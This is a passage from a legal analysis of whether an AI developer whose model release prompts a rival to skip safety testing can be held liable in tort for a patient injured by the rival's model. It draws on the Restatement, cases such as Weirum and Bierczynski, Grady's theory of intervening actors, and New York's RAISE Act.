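Section 449 is the most useful to the patient, and an example from *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009) shows why. A man hands his car keys to someone he knows is very drunk. This is careless only because the drunk may drive badly. If the drunk's bad driving ended the owner's liability, the owner would have a duty to be careful with the keys but would never have to pay for breaking it.

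The Supreme Court of California applied an earlier version of sections 447 and 449 in *McEvoy v. American Pool Corp* (1948). A company that cleaned swimming pools had its workers carry gallons of dangerous chemicals in unsecured glass jugs in their own cars. It knew that the jugs sometimes broke and that the workers gave people lifts. A hit-and-run driver struck one worker's car, and the chemicals burned the worker's mother. The company blamed the driver, but the court held that a jury could find the company liable, because careless drivers are common and it should have expected a crash. The court also explained that a jury must decide whether an intervening act was foreseeable whenever reasonable people could disagree.

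The patient can use section 449 against A only by persuading the court that A's release was negligent *because* B was likely to cut corners. If the court accepts that, B's decision can't be a superseding cause, and A loses that defence. But this argument is harder to make because it challenges A's decision to release the model at all, and courts usually ask whether a driver was speeding rather than whether the trip was worth making. Even with section 449, the patient still has to prove a breach.

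The Restatement (Third), whose rules on this subject came out in 2010, applies a single test: people are liable only for harms that result from the risks that made their conduct tortious. Section 29 states this limit, and section 34 applies it when a force of nature or someone else's independent act also caused the harm. The Restatement calls this "scope of liability" because, as Open Casebook's *Proximate Cause (Scope of Responsibility)* explains, the defendant who acted closest in time or space to the injury isn't always the one who should pay.

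Goldberg and Zipursky illustrate section 34 with a car that stalls on a railway line because its manufacturer was careless. If a sinkhole swallows the car, the manufacturer is not liable for the driver's death, because sinkholes have nothing to do with why stalling is dangerous. For the same reason, the manufacturer is not liable if a train driver deliberately runs the car over. The test treats the deliberate act and the natural event alike, so B's free choice does not by itself relieve A of liability. The court would ask whether a rival's haste was among the risks that made A's release careless.

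A patient can lose a claim against the first developer, A, despite good evidence that A was careless. Suppose A skipped its cybersecurity tests to release first, which was negligent because hackers might misuse its model. A's rival, B, then hurried its own release, and B's model gave the patient the wrong dose. The patient's injury didn't result from the risk that made A negligent, so it falls outside the scope of A's liability.

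The match is better if A releases a dangerous model with poor safeguards and B relaxes its own safeguards in response, as OpenAI's 2025 framework would allow. B's reaction then depends on what was wrong with A's release, and a court could reasonably treat that reaction as one of the risks that made the release careless.

### Whether courts follow the newer test

Goldberg and Zipursky think the Restatement (Third) misdescribes the law. They read section 34 together with section 19, under which conduct can be careless because it foreseeably permits or combines with someone else's misconduct, and section 37, which they think treats almost any contribution to a risk as creating it. On this reading, anyone who unreasonably raises the chance of another person's wrongdoing can be liable, and a jury divides the damages. They call this liability for "negligent enabling", a term from the law professor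 Robert Rabin, and argue that courts have repeatedly refused to impose it.

Courts have often refused to hold one party liable for harm caused by another's later act. In 2004, an Indiana court refused to hold a mobile phone company liable for a crash caused by a driver using its phone, and an Illinois court refused to hold a bank liable for lending a man with a history of moving violations the money for a car. That year the Illinois Supreme Court also rejected claims by shooting victims against gun manufacturers, partly because criminals' acts came between the sale and the shooting. When a thief steals a car and crashes it, about twice as many states bar claims against an owner who left the keys inside as allow them.

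These decisions weaken the patient's case. The phone company made the device that distracted the driver, and the bank's money paid for the car, whereas A only gave B a reason to hurry. A court that wouldn't hold the phone company liable is therefore unlikely to hold A liable.

The disagreement also affects whether a judge or a jury decides the issue. Under the Restatement (Third), the jury normally decides the scope of liability. On Goldberg and Zipursky's view, a judge can dismiss a case like this under special rules for defendants who only created the opportunity for someone else's wrong. A would much prefer the second approach. If a judge dismisses the case early, the patient may never see the internal records that would show why B dropped the test.

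### The radio contest in Weirum

The patient's most useful precedent is *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc* (1975), in which the Supreme Court of California unanimously held a business liable for making other people race. KHJ, a Los Angeles radio station, had 48 percent of the area's teenage listeners, while its nearest rival had 13 percent. KHJ wanted a larger share, and in July 1970 it began a month-long promotion with a budget of about $40,000, which included a contest to find a disc jockey known as "The Real Don Steele".

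On 16 July Steele drove around the city in a conspicuous red car while the station announced where he was heading. The first person to reach him and meet a condition, such as answering a question, won a small cash prize and a brief interview on air. The station mentioned $25 in one announcement and in another told listeners to "get your kids out of the street".

Robert Sentner, aged 17, and Marsha Baime, aged 19, each drove to a theatre in Canoga Park and found that someone else had already won. Neither knew about the other, but both decided to follow Steele to his next stop. They drove at up to 80 miles an hour, each trying to stay closest to his car. When Steele left the freeway, one of them forced another car onto the centre divider, where it overturned and killed its driver. Baime stopped to report the accident. Sentner paused to tell a police officer about it, then caught up with Steele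 and collected a prize.

The dead man's widow and children sued both teenagers, the station's owner and the manufacturer of the car he was driving. Sentner settled for the limits of his insurance policy. The jury cleared the manufacturer and returned a verdict of $300,000 against Baime and the station, and only the station appealed.

KHJ argued that it was entitled to assume that other people would drive carefully. The court replied that this is true only when there is no reason to expect otherwise, and Steele had testified that he noticed cars following him from stop to stop. Using the reasoning of section 449, the court held that the teenagers' recklessness was the very hazard KHJ had created, so it couldn't relieve KHJ of liability. It didn't matter that nobody had been hurt before, because otherwise the first victim of any new danger could never recover.

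KHJ also argued that it had no duty to control what other people did. The court held that this rule protects those who fail to step in, whereas KHJ had created the risk. It compared the case to an earlier one in Utah, where employees on a parade float threw sweets into the crowd and children running to collect them injured a spectator. A couldn't easily rely on the no-duty rule in California either, because releasing a model is an act rather than a failure to step in.

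The court limited its decision. KHJ had warned that a shop would become liable whenever a customer got hurt rushing to a "while-they-last" sale, and that a college would owe a duty to a fan injured while hurrying to buy one of the last tickets. The court answered that KHJ's promotion bore "little resemblance to daily commercial activities". The contest was "a competitive scramble", in which live broadcasts intensified the thrill of being the only winner. When customers hurry to a sale, their haste is "an incidental and unavoidable result" of there not being enough to go round. The shop isn't trying to start a chase on public roads, and it doesn't keep urging people to get there first.

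The court also reasoned that liability depends on whether the gravity and likelihood of the danger outweigh the usefulness of the conduct. Neither entertainment nor advertising revenue could justify a high-speed chase, and KHJ could have entertained its listeners with a safer contest.

The case wasn't about a sale, so the court's remarks on sales don't bind later courts. But they show how the judges kept a ruling on one reckless promotion from making every business liable for harm its customers cause by rushing, and few judges would have joined the ruling without some limit of that kind.

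### Whether a release is more like the contest or the sale

The patient can point to real similarities between A and KHJ. A knows that B is following, just as Steele had seen the cars behind him. AI companies advertise their positions in public rankings, and some allegedly time their launches to spoil a competitor's. The Raines allege that OpenAI moved GPT-4o's launch to the day before Google's event, which, if true, shows that it was trying to be first and wanted everyone to notice.

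A could also release its model more safely by starting with a few customers, publicizing it less or waiting. OpenAI's forecasters predicted that delaying GPT-4 and launching it quietly would reduce acceleration. In *Weirum*, nobody alleged that Steele himself had broken the speed limit. KHJ was liable because of how it made others drive, so A can't escape liability just by showing that it tested its own model thoroughly.

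A's lawyers would answer that A, unlike KHJ, doesn't want a chase. KHJ's contest would have failed if nobody had followed Steele, whereas A would be delighted if B ignored its release and kept testing for another year. A didn't put up the prize either. It comes from customers and investors, who would pay for a better model whether or not A existed. If a shop isn't liable for haste at a sale it organised itself, it would be strange to hold A liable for haste in a market it only competes in.

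The prize is different too, because only one listener could win at each of Steele's stops, whereas an AI company that comes second can still make a great deal of money. The usefulness of the conduct also favours A. People use A's model to write software and do research, and a jury would find those benefits much harder to dismiss than the benefits of a radio contest with a $25 prize.

On the whole, an ordinary release is closer to the sale. A's purpose is to sell a product, and B's hurry is a side effect that A can't entirely avoid if it competes at all. A release is much more like the contest if A set out to make B panic, for instance by choosing a launch date to disrupt B's and publicly daring B to respond. Internal messages would be important evidence of A's purpose, which separates the two cases more clearly than anything about the model.

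An investor may fit KHJ's role better than A does. Suppose an investor promises $10 billion to the first company to build an AI that can run a laboratory by itself. The investor has created a prize for speed, chosen the rules and invited several companies to compete, which looks much more like the radio contest than anything A did.

### Road racing and acting in concert

Unlike KHJ, which organised a race without taking part in it, A is one of the racers. Courts have often decided whether one racing driver is liable for a crash that the other caused. In the Supreme Court of Delaware's *Bierczynski v. Rogers* (1968), two teenage workmates, Robert Race and Ronald Bierczynski, were driving to work in separate cars. According to the plaintiff, Cecil Rogers, they came down a hill almost side by side at 55 or 60 miles an hour, where the limit was 25. Race lost control, and his car slid sideways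 into the car in which Rogers had stopped with his daughter. Bierczynski stayed in his own lane, stopped about 35 feet away and never touched Rogers's car.

The court nevertheless upheld the verdict against both drivers. It held that each participant in a road race is liable to outsiders for the other's bad driving because he "has induced and encouraged the tort". Both drivers denied racing, but the court thought it unimportant whether this was technically a race. The jury could infer a deliberate speed contest from the way they drove, or could infer that Bierczynski had kept up his speed to stop Race from passing, and either inference was enough for liability.

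For this rule the court cited section 876 of the Restatement, on acting in concert. In the Restatement (Second)'s version of that section, published in 1979, a person can be liable for someone else's tort in three situations:

- They commit a tortious act together or follow a common plan.
- The defendant knows that the other person is breaching a duty and gives substantial help or encouragement.
- The defendant gives substantial help towards a tortious result and also breaches a duty of their own to the victim.

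A court can infer an agreement from what people do, so the patient would not need a document in which A and B agreed to race. But liability in *Bierczynski* depended on both drivers being negligent themselves, not just on both wanting to be in front. Bierczynski admitted to driving at 45 in a 25-mile-an-hour zone. If he had driven at 25 while Race sped up to overtake him, nobody would say that he had encouraged Race to crash.

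The racing cases are therefore a good analogy if A and B each dropped tests that a reasonable company would have run, to get ahead of the other. If A tested its model properly and B skimped on testing to catch up, the analogy is poor because A resembles a driver who obeyed the speed limit. The patient then has to rely on *Weirum*.

The Delaware court treated speed contests on public roads as negligent in themselves because a reasonable person wouldn't take part in one. Courts can't say the same about business competition, which antitrust law exists to protect. Even when both companies cut corners, a court would have to identify something wrong in how A competed.

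Courts have also refused to treat companies as acting in concert merely because they copy one another. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California considered claims that makers of DES, a drug given to pregnant women, had relied on each other's testing and marketing. It held that this wasn't concerted action, since imitation is common in any industry and the theory would make nearly every manufacturer liable for its competitors' products. A and B have less in common than those drug makers did, because they are trying to beat each other with different products. Section 876 probably doesn't cover rivals who never agreed on anything, even tacitly. It might cover rivals whose executives had, for example, told each other that both would skip outside testing until the race was over.

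A defendant might cite *Commonwealth v. Root* (1961), in which the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that one racer was not responsible for the other's fatal decision. Root had accepted another driver's challenge to race on a country highway at night, at 70 to 90 miles an hour. The other driver tried to overtake him in a no-passing zone, swerved into the path of an oncoming truck and died. The court overturned Root's conviction for involuntary manslaughter because he hadn't forced the other man to swerve.

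*Root* helps A less than it seems to. It was a criminal case, and the majority's main point was that criminal guilt requires a more direct cause than civil liability does. To show how far civil liability had expanded, the majority described a man who sold a cartridge to a boy under 16 and was liable when the boy got a gun and shot someone. Also, the person who died in *Root* was one of the racers and had chosen the danger, whereas the hospital patient is a bystander, like Rogers.

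The majority added that Root would also have won under tort rules. It quoted an earlier Pennsylvania case, *Kline v. Moyer*, in which a driver had seen an unlit truck parked on the road and swerved into oncoming traffic. Under the rule in that case, a person who negligently creates a danger is no longer liable if someone else knows about the danger and then causes an accident by an independent act of negligence. In dissent, Justice Eagen objected that the majority had left out the second half of the rule, which makes both liable if the later driver notices the danger only when an accident has become inevitable. Eagen also thought that the dead man's attempt to pass was a natural reaction to a race that Root had helped create.

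The rule from *Kline* would probably help A if a court applied it to B. The driver in *Root* had seconds to decide, but B had weeks, and its managers could read the test plan, ask the engineers what might go wrong and reconsider. It is therefore hard to describe B's decision as a reflex that A provoked.

### Grady's free radicals

Mark Grady, in *Proximate Cause Decoded* (2002), proposes that liability depends a lot on what kind of person intervened, which would explain why KHJ was liable for the teenagers' driving when a phone company isn't liable for its customers' driving. Tort law deters only people who have money to lose and enough judgement to care about losing it. Grady calls people who lack these, and who are inclined to get into trouble, "free radicals". His examples are children, criminals, people with mental illness and anonymous crowds. Courts can't do much to influence free radicals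 directly, so they impose liability on responsible people who tempt them.

An English court held a man liable in 1816 after he sent his 13-year-old servant to fetch a loaded gun and she shot a child while playing with it. In 1970, the House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable after guards went to bed and left seven young offenders unsupervised on an island, and the boys took a yacht and crashed it into another. Grady puts *Weirum* in the same group. He thinks that if Bill Gates had raced across Los Angeles for the prize, Gates's conduct would almost certainly have ended the station's liability.

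Courts often release the first wrongdoer from liability when a responsible person with a duty to the victim sees the danger and recklessly does nothing. In Grady's example, a 1908 Arkansas case, a company carelessly threw away live blasting caps. A boy found them, and his parents let him keep them even though they knew the caps might be live. He traded them to another child, who was injured. The court held that the parents' failure ended the company's liability.

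The result is different if the second person is merely careless. In a North Carolina case, a dealer fitted a wheel badly, it came off and stranded the buyer on a busy road, and an inattentive driver hit him. Both the dealer and the driver were liable.

Grady's account is awkward for the patient, because the worse B behaved, the less likely A is to be liable. If B's board read a memo warning of dosing errors and launched anyway, a court would probably release A. If an exhausted engineer at B misread a test result because the schedule was so tight, A might still be liable. An email telling staff to drop a round of tests to launch before a competitor would be excellent proof both that the competitor's plans caused the change and that B knew what it was doing. Since corner-cutting is nearly always deliberate, the best evidence of factual cause will often strengthen A's defence.

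The patient could still argue that B is a free radical. B would be judgment-proof in a catastrophe, even though an AI company with directors, lawyers and a safety team looks responsible. Grady's account offers some support for treating ordinary people as free radicals in special circumstances. In 1822 a New York court decided a case about a balloonist whose flight drew a crowd that trampled a farmer's crops. Most people in the crowd were probably respectable, but Grady argues that anonymity made them reckless and, in effect, judgment-proof. The size of a possible catastrophe may have the same effect on AI companies.

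Being unable to pay isn't enough to make someone a free radical. The parents in the Arkansas case had little money, and the court still treated them as responsible people whose decision ended the company's liability. In a later article, *The Free Radicals of Tort*, Grady describes free radicals by reference to groups whose members typically lack rationality, and AI companies aren't such a group. In the economic models of racing, firms take dangerous risks because they calculate well.

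B can also pay for most injuries, including the patient's, so the argument fails in the ordinary case. For a true catastrophe, A couldn't pay either, so shifting liability to A wouldn't put it on someone whom damages can deter. The argument has some force only for harms that would bankrupt B but not A, such as a $5 billion loss caused by a small start-up competing with a very large company.

The encouragement must also go beyond everyday temptations. Grady notes that a man who shows a roll of banknotes while paying a bill probably isn't liable to someone a fleeing thief knocks down, because thieves have so many other opportunities. In an industry where leading companies release new models every month or two, one more release may count as an everyday temptation. The release of ChatGPT in 2022 is much more likely to count as unusual encouragement.

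Grady's categories are a way to predict decisions, and courts don't have to use them. But they explain the cases quite well, and they suggest that a judge would need to make new law to hold A liable. The risk of a catastrophe might be a good reason to make new law, though a legislature is better placed to do so than a judge deciding one injured patient's case.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature at one stage adopted a rule about intervening actors in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which deals with catastrophic risk from the most capable models. In the bill as introduced, published by the New York State Senate, harm inflicted by an intervening human counted as the developer's only if the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely" for that person to inflict it. Firm A might well have met that test if its release made B's dangerous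 launch more likely.

The version that the legislature first passed was much stricter. According to the New York State Senate's text, the harm counted only if all three of these were true:

- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing it about.
- The other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities.
- The developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols.

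The patient might satisfy the first condition but would struggle with the second, since it isn't enough that B *might* hurry. The claim would probably fail on the third, because A could have avoided rushing B by waiting or launching quietly, but neither is obviously a design, a security measure or a safety protocol. The rule fits a hurried competitor badly, though it would have suited a case where a criminal misuses A's own model.

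None of this is in the final law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendment repealed and replaced the original article. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, confirms that the "substantial factor" and "probable consequence" requirements were removed. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

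The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve "a frontier model", but the Act doesn't specify that the model must be the developer's own. A lawyer could therefore argue that A's release creates a catastrophic risk if it makes B release a dangerous model.

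Even if a court accepted that reading, the patient would gain very little. One patient's overdose is far below the threshold. The Act mainly requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks and to report serious incidents involving their own models, so A could comply without considering what B might do. The Act also gives injured people no right to sue under it. Only the attorney general can sue for breaches of its duties, for penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

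Two other provisions leave the dispute between A and B unchanged. The Act doesn't limit rights or remedies under existing law, so the patient can still bring an ordinary tort claim. It also doesn't stop a large developer from arguing that someone else is responsible for the harm, so A can still blame B. Whether that defence succeeds will depend on New York's ordinary tort law, which isn't promising for the patient. In 2001, the state's highest court rejected a negligent-marketing theory against gun manufacturers, repeating that a defendant "generally has no duty to control the conduct of third persons" (quoted in Goldberg and Zipursky).

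## What the first developer had to foresee, and why foresight may not be enough

Several of the rules that could keep Firm A liable despite Firm B's decision depend on what A should have expected, which lawyers can describe in more or less detail. A certainly knew that its competitors would respond somehow, as competitors do to nearly every product launch. It may have known that at least one of them would cut its safety testing. It can't have known that B would drop the test for dosing errors and that a particular hospital patient would get the wrong dose. The patient's lawyers will therefore describe the risk broadly, and A's lawyers narrowly.

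### How much detail courts require

American courts consider foreseeability at three stages of a negligence case (Abungu 2026, *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*). The judge usually considers it when deciding whether A owed the patient a duty of care. The jury considers it when deciding whether A was careless, and again when deciding whether the injury falls within the scope of A's liability.

A broad description of the foreseeable risk is enough to show carelessness. Abungu borrows an example from the law professor Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same dangers. So the patient doesn't have to show that A foresaw a dosing error to show that A was careless.

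Scope of liability requires a closer match between the injury and the foreseeable risk, but not an exact one. A Connecticut court said the injury must be "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". Courts can be lenient about how the injury came about. In 1938 a New York court held that a bystander's death was foreseeable when a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell on the victim while people were removing the taxi. If A should have foreseen that a hurried rival's model would injure people, an injury from a wrong dose is hardly surprising when the rival sells the model to hospitals.

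The patient may have more trouble establishing duty. Judges in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability when deciding duty, but most states still do, and most of those look closely at the facts of the individual case. In New York, for example, a judge considers the relationship between the parties, and A had no relationship with the patient. Abungu worries that judges in such states dismiss good claims before a jury can hear them.

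The most important question is therefore whether A should have foreseen that a rival would cut its testing enough to make its product dangerous. It isn't enough that A foresaw some response, because B could have lowered its prices or hired more testers, and neither would have hurt anyone.

The level of detail also changes the probability. Suppose A's analysts had predicted a 90 percent chance that B would bring its launch forward. If it did, they saw a 30 percent chance that it would drop important tests, and if it dropped them, a 20 percent chance that someone would be injured as a result. The chance of an injury was then

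$$0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.054.$$

The patient's lawyer could truthfully tell the jury that A was 90 percent sure B would hurry, and A's lawyer could truthfully reply that A was about 95 percent sure there would be no injury. A 5 percent chance of serious injury can easily be enough for negligence, but that depends on what A would have had to give up to avoid it.

### Why a rule for AI agents stops at the developer's own

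Abungu proposes a more generous rule for people injured by AI agents that work with little or no human supervision. Some judges now examine the details of a case when deciding whether the defendant owed a duty of care. Under the proposal, they would instead treat as foreseeable any personal injury from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an agent that the defendant developed. In the article's example, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. The developer would argue that nobody could have predicted that error, but it would still owe a duty of care. The family would have to prove carelessness and proximate cause.

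This rule would help our hospital patient sue B, but not A, which didn't develop the agent. Abungu argues that AI is unpredictable largely because developers chose designs that perform well but are hard to interpret, so they shouldn't escape liability by pointing to that unpredictability. This reasoning doesn't extend easily to A, because although A may not have been able to predict what B's managers would do, it didn't make them unpredictable.

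A judge could still use the method to recognise a new category of injuries, those caused by models that a rival tested less because of the defendant's release. But Abungu's category is manageable partly because each developer answers only for its own agents, whereas the new one would make A answer for all of its competitors' agents.

### What developers have said about races

The leading developers had considered the risk of races. OpenAI's 2018 charter expressed concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". In March 2023, Anthropic's essay *Core Views on AI Safety* warned that rapid progress might trigger races in which companies or countries deploy untrustworthy AI systems. The essay also said that Anthropic had trained the first version of its Claude model in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Also in March 2023, OpenAI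 disclosed that it had commissioned forecasts of how the launch of GPT-4 would affect the acceleration of AI development.

These statements connect competition with inadequate safety, which is about as specific as the patient needs them to be about the kind of risk. They are less useful for showing how likely the harm was, because none predicts that a particular rival would drop particular tests. A jury could reasonably conclude that A knew races were dangerous without concluding that A expected this release to make B careless.

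Some of a developer's remarks about its competitors can help both sides in a lawsuit. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* cites an April 2026 interview in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company's newest model, which had powerful hacking abilities, was "not a special model". He expected other companies to have equally capable models soon. A plaintiff could use this to show that Anthropic knew its rivals were close behind, which is when some economic models predict the worst corner-cutting, while Anthropic could argue that its rivals would have reached the same point anyway.

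The most recent evidence comes from the redactions in METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose the redactions. Anthropic said it removed the information because it could accelerate other AI developers. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, repeated this on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), a letter to a House of Commons committee. White also called the information "highly commercially sensitive" and mentioned that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for companies to "pace the frontier".

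For a plaintiff, White's letter is better evidence than METR's report, because an executive wrote it on the company's behalf. Anthropic was worried that competitors would learn something from the report that helped them develop AI faster, but it didn't say that they would test less after seeing a new Claude model. The redactions are therefore decent evidence that Anthropic foresaw one way of shortening timelines, but weak evidence that it foresaw competitors cutting corners. They also came too late to prove directly what Anthropic expected from a model it had released that spring. Companies often hide research from competitors for purely commercial reasons, too.

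Anthropic could add that it removed the information to guard against acceleration, as a careful company would. The plaintiff's best reply is that a company so worried about what its rivals might learn from a report should have worried at least as much about releasing the model. That seems a fair point to put to a jury, but it doesn't settle whether the release was careless, since the model may have been far more useful to the public than the removed passages would have been.

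Knowledge of a particular launch would be much more damaging to A than any general statement. Ramakrishnan cites a complaint alleging that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, approved the release of GPT-4o through a joint safety board "with full knowledge that safety testing had been truncated". If a plaintiff could prove that A had similar knowledge about B's launch, foreseeability would be hard to dispute. But A will rarely know this much about a competitor's testing unless someone who has just left B tells it.

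### Should candour cost a company more?

Suppose A has warned about races for years and paid for forecasts of how its rivals would react, while firm C has released an equally powerful model without ever mentioning races. It would be perverse if A lost in court because of its warnings and C won because it had kept quiet.

For compensatory damages, a court can largely avoid this result. Negligence depends on what a reasonable developer should have known as well as what the defendant knew. The industry has discussed the danger of races for years, so C should have known about it too. If the court relies on that common knowledge, A's general warnings add very little to the case against A.

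Punitive damages are harder, because they depend on the defendant's state of mind. A company that knew of a serious danger and ignored it is more blameworthy than one that overlooked it. OpenAI, for instance, launched GPT-4 without the further delay that its forecasters had recently said would reduce acceleration. A plaintiff's lawyer would use that forecast as evidence that OpenAI knew of the risk, so OpenAI would have been legally safer if it had not asked for it.

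Ramakrishnan sees this as a general weakness of tort law. When a company investigates its products' risks, it can use the work to show it was careful, but it also creates evidence for plaintiffs' lawyers. Regulators counteract this in many industries by requiring tests and disclosures. Without a comparable regulator for AI, a purely self-interested company has more reason not to investigate. Switching to strict liability would at best partly solve the problem, because evidence of blameworthy conduct would still increase punitive damages and probably awards for pain and suffering.

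The problem is probably worse for race risk than for ordinary product testing. If A doesn't test its own model, the model may fail and A will lose customers. But A loses nothing commercially by not studying how its release affects B's testing, so even a small legal penalty for doing that research might be enough to deter A from it.

On balance, general warnings about races shouldn't increase a company's exposure to liability. A detailed internal prediction that B would drop its biological tests if A launched in March should count, because it gives A's managers a specific outcome to prevent. The jury should then hear how the managers responded. If they considered waiting, warned B or launched more quietly, the forecast may well help A.

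A legislature could go further and keep such forecasts out of private lawsuits if the company gave them to a regulator before the launch. Nearly every state already gives some protection to hospitals' internal reviews of their doctors, so that reviewers will be frank. Plaintiffs should still be able to get the underlying facts, because otherwise companies would label those facts as forecasts to keep them out of court.

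The dispute over METR's report suggests how confidential disclosure might work. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, replied to Anthropic the same day. He wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety, and he asked for the unredacted report in confidence by 11 December (Byrne, 2026). If Anthropic sincerely fears speeding up its competitors, this request largely addresses that fear, because the committee could examine the evidence without any competitor seeing it.

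### When a release is unreasonable

A company isn't negligent just because it foresaw harm. Car companies can predict fairly accurately how many people will die in their cars next year. The patient also has to show that releasing the model, or releasing it in that way or at that time, was unreasonable.

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand described this comparison with a formula. If $C$ is the cost of a precaution, $p$ the probability of harm without it and $L$ the size of the loss, then failing to take the precaution is negligent when

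$$C < pL.$$

Here $pL$ should include only the harm that the precaution would prevent. Suppose the precaution is to delay A's release by a month. The delay would cost A $50 million in profit and its users $150 million in benefits, so $C$ is $200 million. If the delay would prevent $20 million of expected injuries from rivals' models, A acts reasonably by releasing now, even if it foresees those injuries. But suppose the delay would also remove a one-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. That adds $1 billion of expected harm, so releasing now would be negligent.

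In that example, the release is unreasonable only because of the risk of catastrophe. Under the Restatement (Third), the patient's injury must result from the risk that made A careless, and A would argue that a wrong dose has nothing to do with an engineered pandemic. The patient could reply that both come from the same danger, badly tested AI, but a court might well disagree. A plaintiff with an ordinary injury may therefore be unable to rely on the risk that best shows A was careless.

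Some of the benefits of A's release also come through B. If A has to answer for the people B's early release injures, it should also get credit for the people that release helps, because it would be inconsistent to count the harms from several companies' releases but the benefits from only one. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a model with powerful hacking abilities helps criminals break into computers but may help defenders more.

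Ramakrishnan does give the patient some support for arguing that a release can be negligent at all, by rejecting Weil's view that courts won't judge the decision to release. The article cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Social norms let a driver take a longer, prettier route, but they don't let a company release an AI system that may well behave dangerously.

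This argument is convincing when A's own model is dangerous. It is much less convincing when A's model is safe and the only complaint is that its release made B panic, because society strongly approves of making a better product than a competitor's. A can't win just by showing that the whole industry releases models this quickly, because courts can find an industry's customs careless, as Abungu points out. But the patient would still have to say what a reasonable company would have done instead.

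That answer also affects factual cause. The injury must result from whatever made A's conduct unreasonable. Ramakrishnan says scholars call this requirement "tortious-aspect causation". Suppose a reasonable company would have released six weeks later than A did, and B would then have tested its model for six weeks longer. If B would have run the dosing test in those six weeks, A's carelessness caused the injury. If B had scheduled the test for month five, the patient would have received the wrong dose anyway.

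### Foreseeable harm without a duty

Competition has always hurt people in foreseeable ways. In 1410, two schoolmasters in Gloucester sued a third who had opened a rival school and forced them to lower their fees. They lost, because the law gave no remedy for losses caused by honest competition. By the same principle, B can't sue A for taking its customers with a better model. This doesn't decide the patient's case, since the patient isn't a competitor and was physically injured, but it does mean the patient has to point to something wrong with the release other than its success.

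Courts sometimes find no duty of care even when they accept that the harm was foreseeable. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), a woman caught COVID-19 from her husband, who had allegedly caught it at work because his employer ignored health rules. The Supreme Court of California accepted that employers could foresee such infections, but held that they owed no duty to workers' families because of the burden this liability would place on businesses and the community.

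The Restatement (Third) applies similar reasoning to ordinary commerce. An effective billboard may foreseeably distract drivers, and a car dealer may foreseeably sell to someone who drives badly. A judge should consider public policy before letting a jury decide such cases, and courts have held that dealers needn't check whether their customers have valid licences. Ramakrishnan thinks judges may need to dismiss many AI misuse claims early for the same reason, though without making developers immune. A's lawyers would argue that releasing a good model is at least as ordinary as putting up a billboard. A judge worried about catastrophe might disagree, but would have to explain how to hold A liable without making every competitive launch a matter for a jury.

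### Harm that spreads through a market

In *Bank of America Corp. v. City of Miami* (2017), the US Supreme Court considered how far liability should extend when harm spreads through a market. Miami alleged that two banks had breached the Fair Housing Act by giving Black and Latino borrowers worse loans than similar white borrowers received. According to the city, many of those borrowers lost their homes and the empty houses lowered property values in their neighbourhoods, which reduced the city's property tax revenue and increased its spending on services such as policing.

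A lower court had allowed the case to proceed because these losses were foreseeable. All eight justices who took part agreed that this wasn't enough. The Court reasoned that housing is so connected with the rest of the economy that a violation can cause far-reaching "ripples of harm", and that Congress hadn't meant to provide a remedy for all of them. Miami had to show "some direct relation" between the banks' conduct and its losses. The Court noted that damages in such cases generally don't go beyond the first step in the causal chain, but left the lower courts to decide exactly where the limit was.

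This reasoning applies closely to timeline shortening, which is a problem for the plaintiff. A's release pushes B to move faster, B's success brings more money into the industry, and Firms C and D speed up too. Within a year nearly everyone has been affected in some way, and A may have foreseen all of it.

The decision doesn't bind a state court applying its own tort law. The justices were interpreting a federal statute, and they assumed that Congress meant it to follow ordinary principles of causation. Each state's highest court has the final say on that state's common law, and may decide that foreseeability is enough or that A owed no duty at all. But a state judge can still find the reasoning persuasive, because state courts also have to decide how far along a chain of consequences liability extends.

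State courts have set similar limits. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes, local businesses sued the gas company because they had lost customers. The losses were foreseeable, but the Supreme Court of California ruled against the businesses in 2019, partly because it saw no sensible way to decide which businesses could recover.

The hospital patient is in a better position than Miami or those businesses because the patient was physically injured directly, while they lost money because other people were harmed. A court could draw a clear line by letting people sue A only for bodily injuries from B's model. It would still have to accept a causal chain of more than one step, since A's release affected the patient only through B's decision.

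### Drug companies and their imitators

Courts rarely make a company pay for injuries caused by another company's product. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the Supreme Court of California rejected claims against companies whose pumps and valves had been used on a warship alongside other manufacturers' asbestos. The companies could have foreseen the combination, but the asbestos that caused the harm wasn't theirs. The court also doubted that a manufacturer could insure against the unknown risks of every product that people might use with its own. A would have the same difficulty insuring against harm caused by B.

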